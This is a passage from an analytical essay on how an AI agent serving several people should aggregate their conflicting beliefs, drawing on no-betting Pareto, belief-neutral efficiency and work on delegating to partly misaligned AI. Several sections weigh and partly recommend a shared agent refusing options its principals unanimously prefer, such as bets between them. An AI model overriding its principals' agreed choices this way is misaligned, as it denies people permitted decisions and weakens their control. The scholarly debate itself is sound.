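Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that a suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the people involved, the change raises the weighted sum of their utilities in at least one state. The winner-takes-all policy fails this condition with equal weights, because the total falls from 40 to 30 whether the cake is red or green. So if a change fails the test, there are some utility weights for which a pooled agent would not prefer the change under any prior.

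They also show that when people want a change that fails the test, at least two of them would have accepted a pure bet if they had started with no risk. This makes it harder for those people to claim that they only wanted to share risks. A computer can run the test quickly by linear programming. The test requires only people's utilities, because their willingness to take part shows what they prefer given their own beliefs.

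The test can approve a deal that one party thinks is a mistake for the other. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, an entrepreneur called Ada will work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half her company's profits. She puts the chance of success at 90%, while her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30%. At 30% the deal is still worthwhile for Babbage, but he thinks it is a mistake for Ada, who will hardly see her children. The deal passes because both would gain if the chance were 90%. It fails Gayer and colleagues' stricter test, which requires everyone to expect each person to gain, because Babbage doesn't expect Ada to gain. They motivate the stricter test with a father who tells his daughter that if she trusts her own beliefs, she should have warned the other party to stay away.

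The shared belief that lets a deal pass the no-betting test can be absurd. In *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, Qu (2017) imagines two people who agree that a pillow has a 10% chance of containing valuable goose down. One is 80% sure that it contains polyester, and the other is 80% sure that it contains ordinary feathers. Under their deal, each gains $30 if it is goose down. Otherwise, whoever guessed right gains $10 and the other loses $100. Each expects to gain $1 on average. Both would also expect to gain if goose down were 70% likely and the other fillings equally likely, so the deal passes the test. But if the chance of goose down is 10%, as both believe, they lose a combined $75 on average.

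Qu therefore requires the shared belief to match people's beliefs wherever they all agree. This solves the pillow problem only when the agreement is exact. If one person raised their estimate for goose down from 10% to 11%, the rule would permit 70% again. It would be safer to consider only mixtures of the beliefs people actually hold, which would keep the estimate for goose down between 10% and 11%.

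A change that fails the test can also pass if it is split into two steps. In an example adapted from Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, Alice and Bob start with nothing. The first change gives Alice 2 if the cake is red and −1 if it is green, while Bob gets −3 and 2. Both want it, and both would expect to gain if they shared any probability of red between 1/3 and 2/5. The second change moves Alice to 4 and −4 and Bob to −4 and 4. Both want this too, and both would expect to gain from it at any shared probability between 3/5 and 2/3. Together the changes amount to a simple bet on the colour, and there is no shared probability at which both would expect to gain from that.

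Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that steps like these can't add up to a bet if none of them increases the total amount of money in any state. In the example, the first change adds 1 to the total if the cake is green. A shared agent often produces new value, so it can't rely on this result and should apply the test to whole policies instead of single steps.

No-betting Pareto also doesn't rank a bet that fails its test below not betting. Alice and Bob still prefer the winner-takes-all policy, so the criterion leaves it and the even split unranked. That may suit economists who only want to know when the standard argument for free trade applies, but a robot that has to act must choose a policy.

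### The belief-neutral criterion

Brunnermeier and colleagues do rank sharing above betting. Their belief-neutral criterion compares total utility under every mixture of people's beliefs. This test did not settle Alice's treatment, but it does settle the cake case, because with equal utility weights the even split has the higher total under every mixture.

They justify this by extending the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm someone else. By Alice's beliefs, replacing the even split with the winner-takes-all policy adds 7 to her own expected utility and takes 17 from Bob's. Bob's beliefs imply the same with the names reversed. If Alice and Bob take their own beliefs seriously, each is choosing to harm the other by more than they gain. One could reply that both have agreed to the policy and neither expects to be harmed. Brunnermeier and colleagues call the harm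 an externality, the economists' term for harm that one person's choice does to someone else, and admit in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with this use of the term.

The criterion also assumes that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and a shared agent may not know this. Brunnermeier and colleagues set aside disagreements that come from different priors, and they suggest looking for evidence of distortion. For instance, people who invest heavily in their own employer or industry tend to lose money on those investments, which suggests that they don't have better information. But Alice and Bob have heard each other out and still disagree, and nothing shows that either has reasoned badly, so an agent that overrules them has to rely on the argument about harm alone.

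The two criteria differ most in how much betting they allow. The two people with logarithmic utility who gave the first state probabilities of 60% and 40% would trade until each had 60% of the good in the state they thought more likely. Under the belief-neutral criterion, a division is efficient only if each person's share is the same in both states. Gayer and colleagues explain that under no-betting Pareto, no division improves on an even split, on the division the two people would trade to, or on any division in between. No-betting Pareto therefore allows as much betting as the two people want without requiring any.

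An option is inefficient under both criteria if, by everyone's beliefs, some alternative is better for everyone. This suggests that a cautious shared agent should follow its principals' unanimous preferences unless the option they prefer is worse under every mixture of their beliefs. With equal utility weights, the agent would refuse the duel and the winner-takes-all policy but provide Alice's treatment.

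However, under this rule the agent again has circular preferences over Alice's ticket on red and Bob's ticket on green. It would buy both tickets, because each purchase is better under some mixture, but having neither is better than having both under every mixture. No agent with a single prior could behave this way, so the rule makes the agent more deferential to its principals but somewhat less consistent.

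An agent has fewer bets to refuse if its principals admit uncertainty about their own probabilities. In earlier results that Nakamura reports, people each accept a set of priors and divide a total that doesn't depend on the state. Sharing without bets is then Pareto-optimal if and only if at least one prior is plausible to all of them. So if Alice and Bob give only ranges for the probability of red, and the ranges overlap, an agent that shares the cake without a bet isn't overruling anyone.

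### Deferring to a better-informed agent

An agent may also know more than any of its principals, who may then want it to act on its own beliefs. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when one person should let an AI system decide for her. If the system shares her values, she should hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts its beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least t, she also expects that quantity to be at least t. They credit this theorem to a 2021 paper by Dorst and colleagues.

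Alice can defer to the agent's evidence without deferring to its prior. She doesn't fully trust the newly pooled prior, because she knows that its 50% for green comes from averaging her opinion with Bob's, and she still gives green 10%. But she would trust the agent's report after it had looked at the cake, since all three agree about what looking reveals.

Suppose the agent reads medical trials of Alice's treatment whose results are three times as likely if the treatment fails as if it works, and Alice and Bob accept its reading of them. Alice's probability that the treatment works falls from 90% to 75%, still above the 60% at which it becomes worthwhile, while the pooled probability falls from 50% to 25%. If the agent refuses the treatment, it relies on a pooled prior that she rejects. If the results are instead nine times as likely when the treatment fails, her own probability falls to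 50% and she no longer wants it. An agent with strong evidence can persuade her, so it has little need to overrule her.

Accurate beliefs aren't enough to justify overruling a principal if the agent's values differ from hers. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8, so a woman who always opens it expects to gain 2. She could instead let an adviser decide after he has looked in another box and ruled out one of the values. If he shared her interests, she would expect to gain 2.33. But suppose his payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. Her expected gain then falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

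A shared agent always has somewhat different values from Alice's, because it also serves Bob. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that she should let such an agent decide everything only if learning its beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences. They find that delegating particular kinds of decisions is much easier to justify, because she only has to expect better results on the problems likely to come up. An agent that gives her access to better options can be worth using even if it is partly misaligned. Alice might reasonably make her own medical decisions but let a pooled agent run the heating and order the groceries, especially if she and Bob can afford a better agent together.

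### Agreeing to pool

Whether pooling overrules Alice and Bob also depends on whether they agreed to it. If they already know they disagree about the cake, neither would choose pooling for that decision, because each expects to do better by betting.

They might well choose it before they know what they will disagree about. Suppose Alice considers all the future cakes on which she and Bob will each be 90% sure of a different colour, and one of them must be right. If she thinks Bob is as reliable as she is, she expects to be right half the time, so the winner-takes-all policy is worth 15 to her on average. She would rather share unless she expects to be right in more than two thirds of their disagreements, and at most one of them can be right that often.

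To agree to this, Alice has to distrust the confidence she will feel later. That can be reasonable. Duffie mentions a finding that 94% of university professors think they are better at their jobs than their average colleague. A professor who knows this could sensibly accept a rule that discounts her own opinion in disputes with her colleagues.

An agreement made at this stage answers much of the objection about consenting adults, because Alice and Bob have consented to pool their beliefs. It also makes the choice of weights fairer, since neither of them knows yet which decisions the weights will affect. But it doesn't settle what the agent should do if Alice becomes sure that the cake is red and wants to withdraw. If she can leave whenever she likes, she and Bob will replace the pooled agent each time they both want to bet. If she can't, the agent overrules her present judgement because of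 an earlier promise.

The promise also binds only the people who made it. Gayer and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is particularly strong for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The same concern applies to an agent whose principals are companies or governments. Their leaders can agree to bet or to pool their beliefs, but if the leaders are wrong, much of the loss will fall on employees and citizens who never agreed to either.
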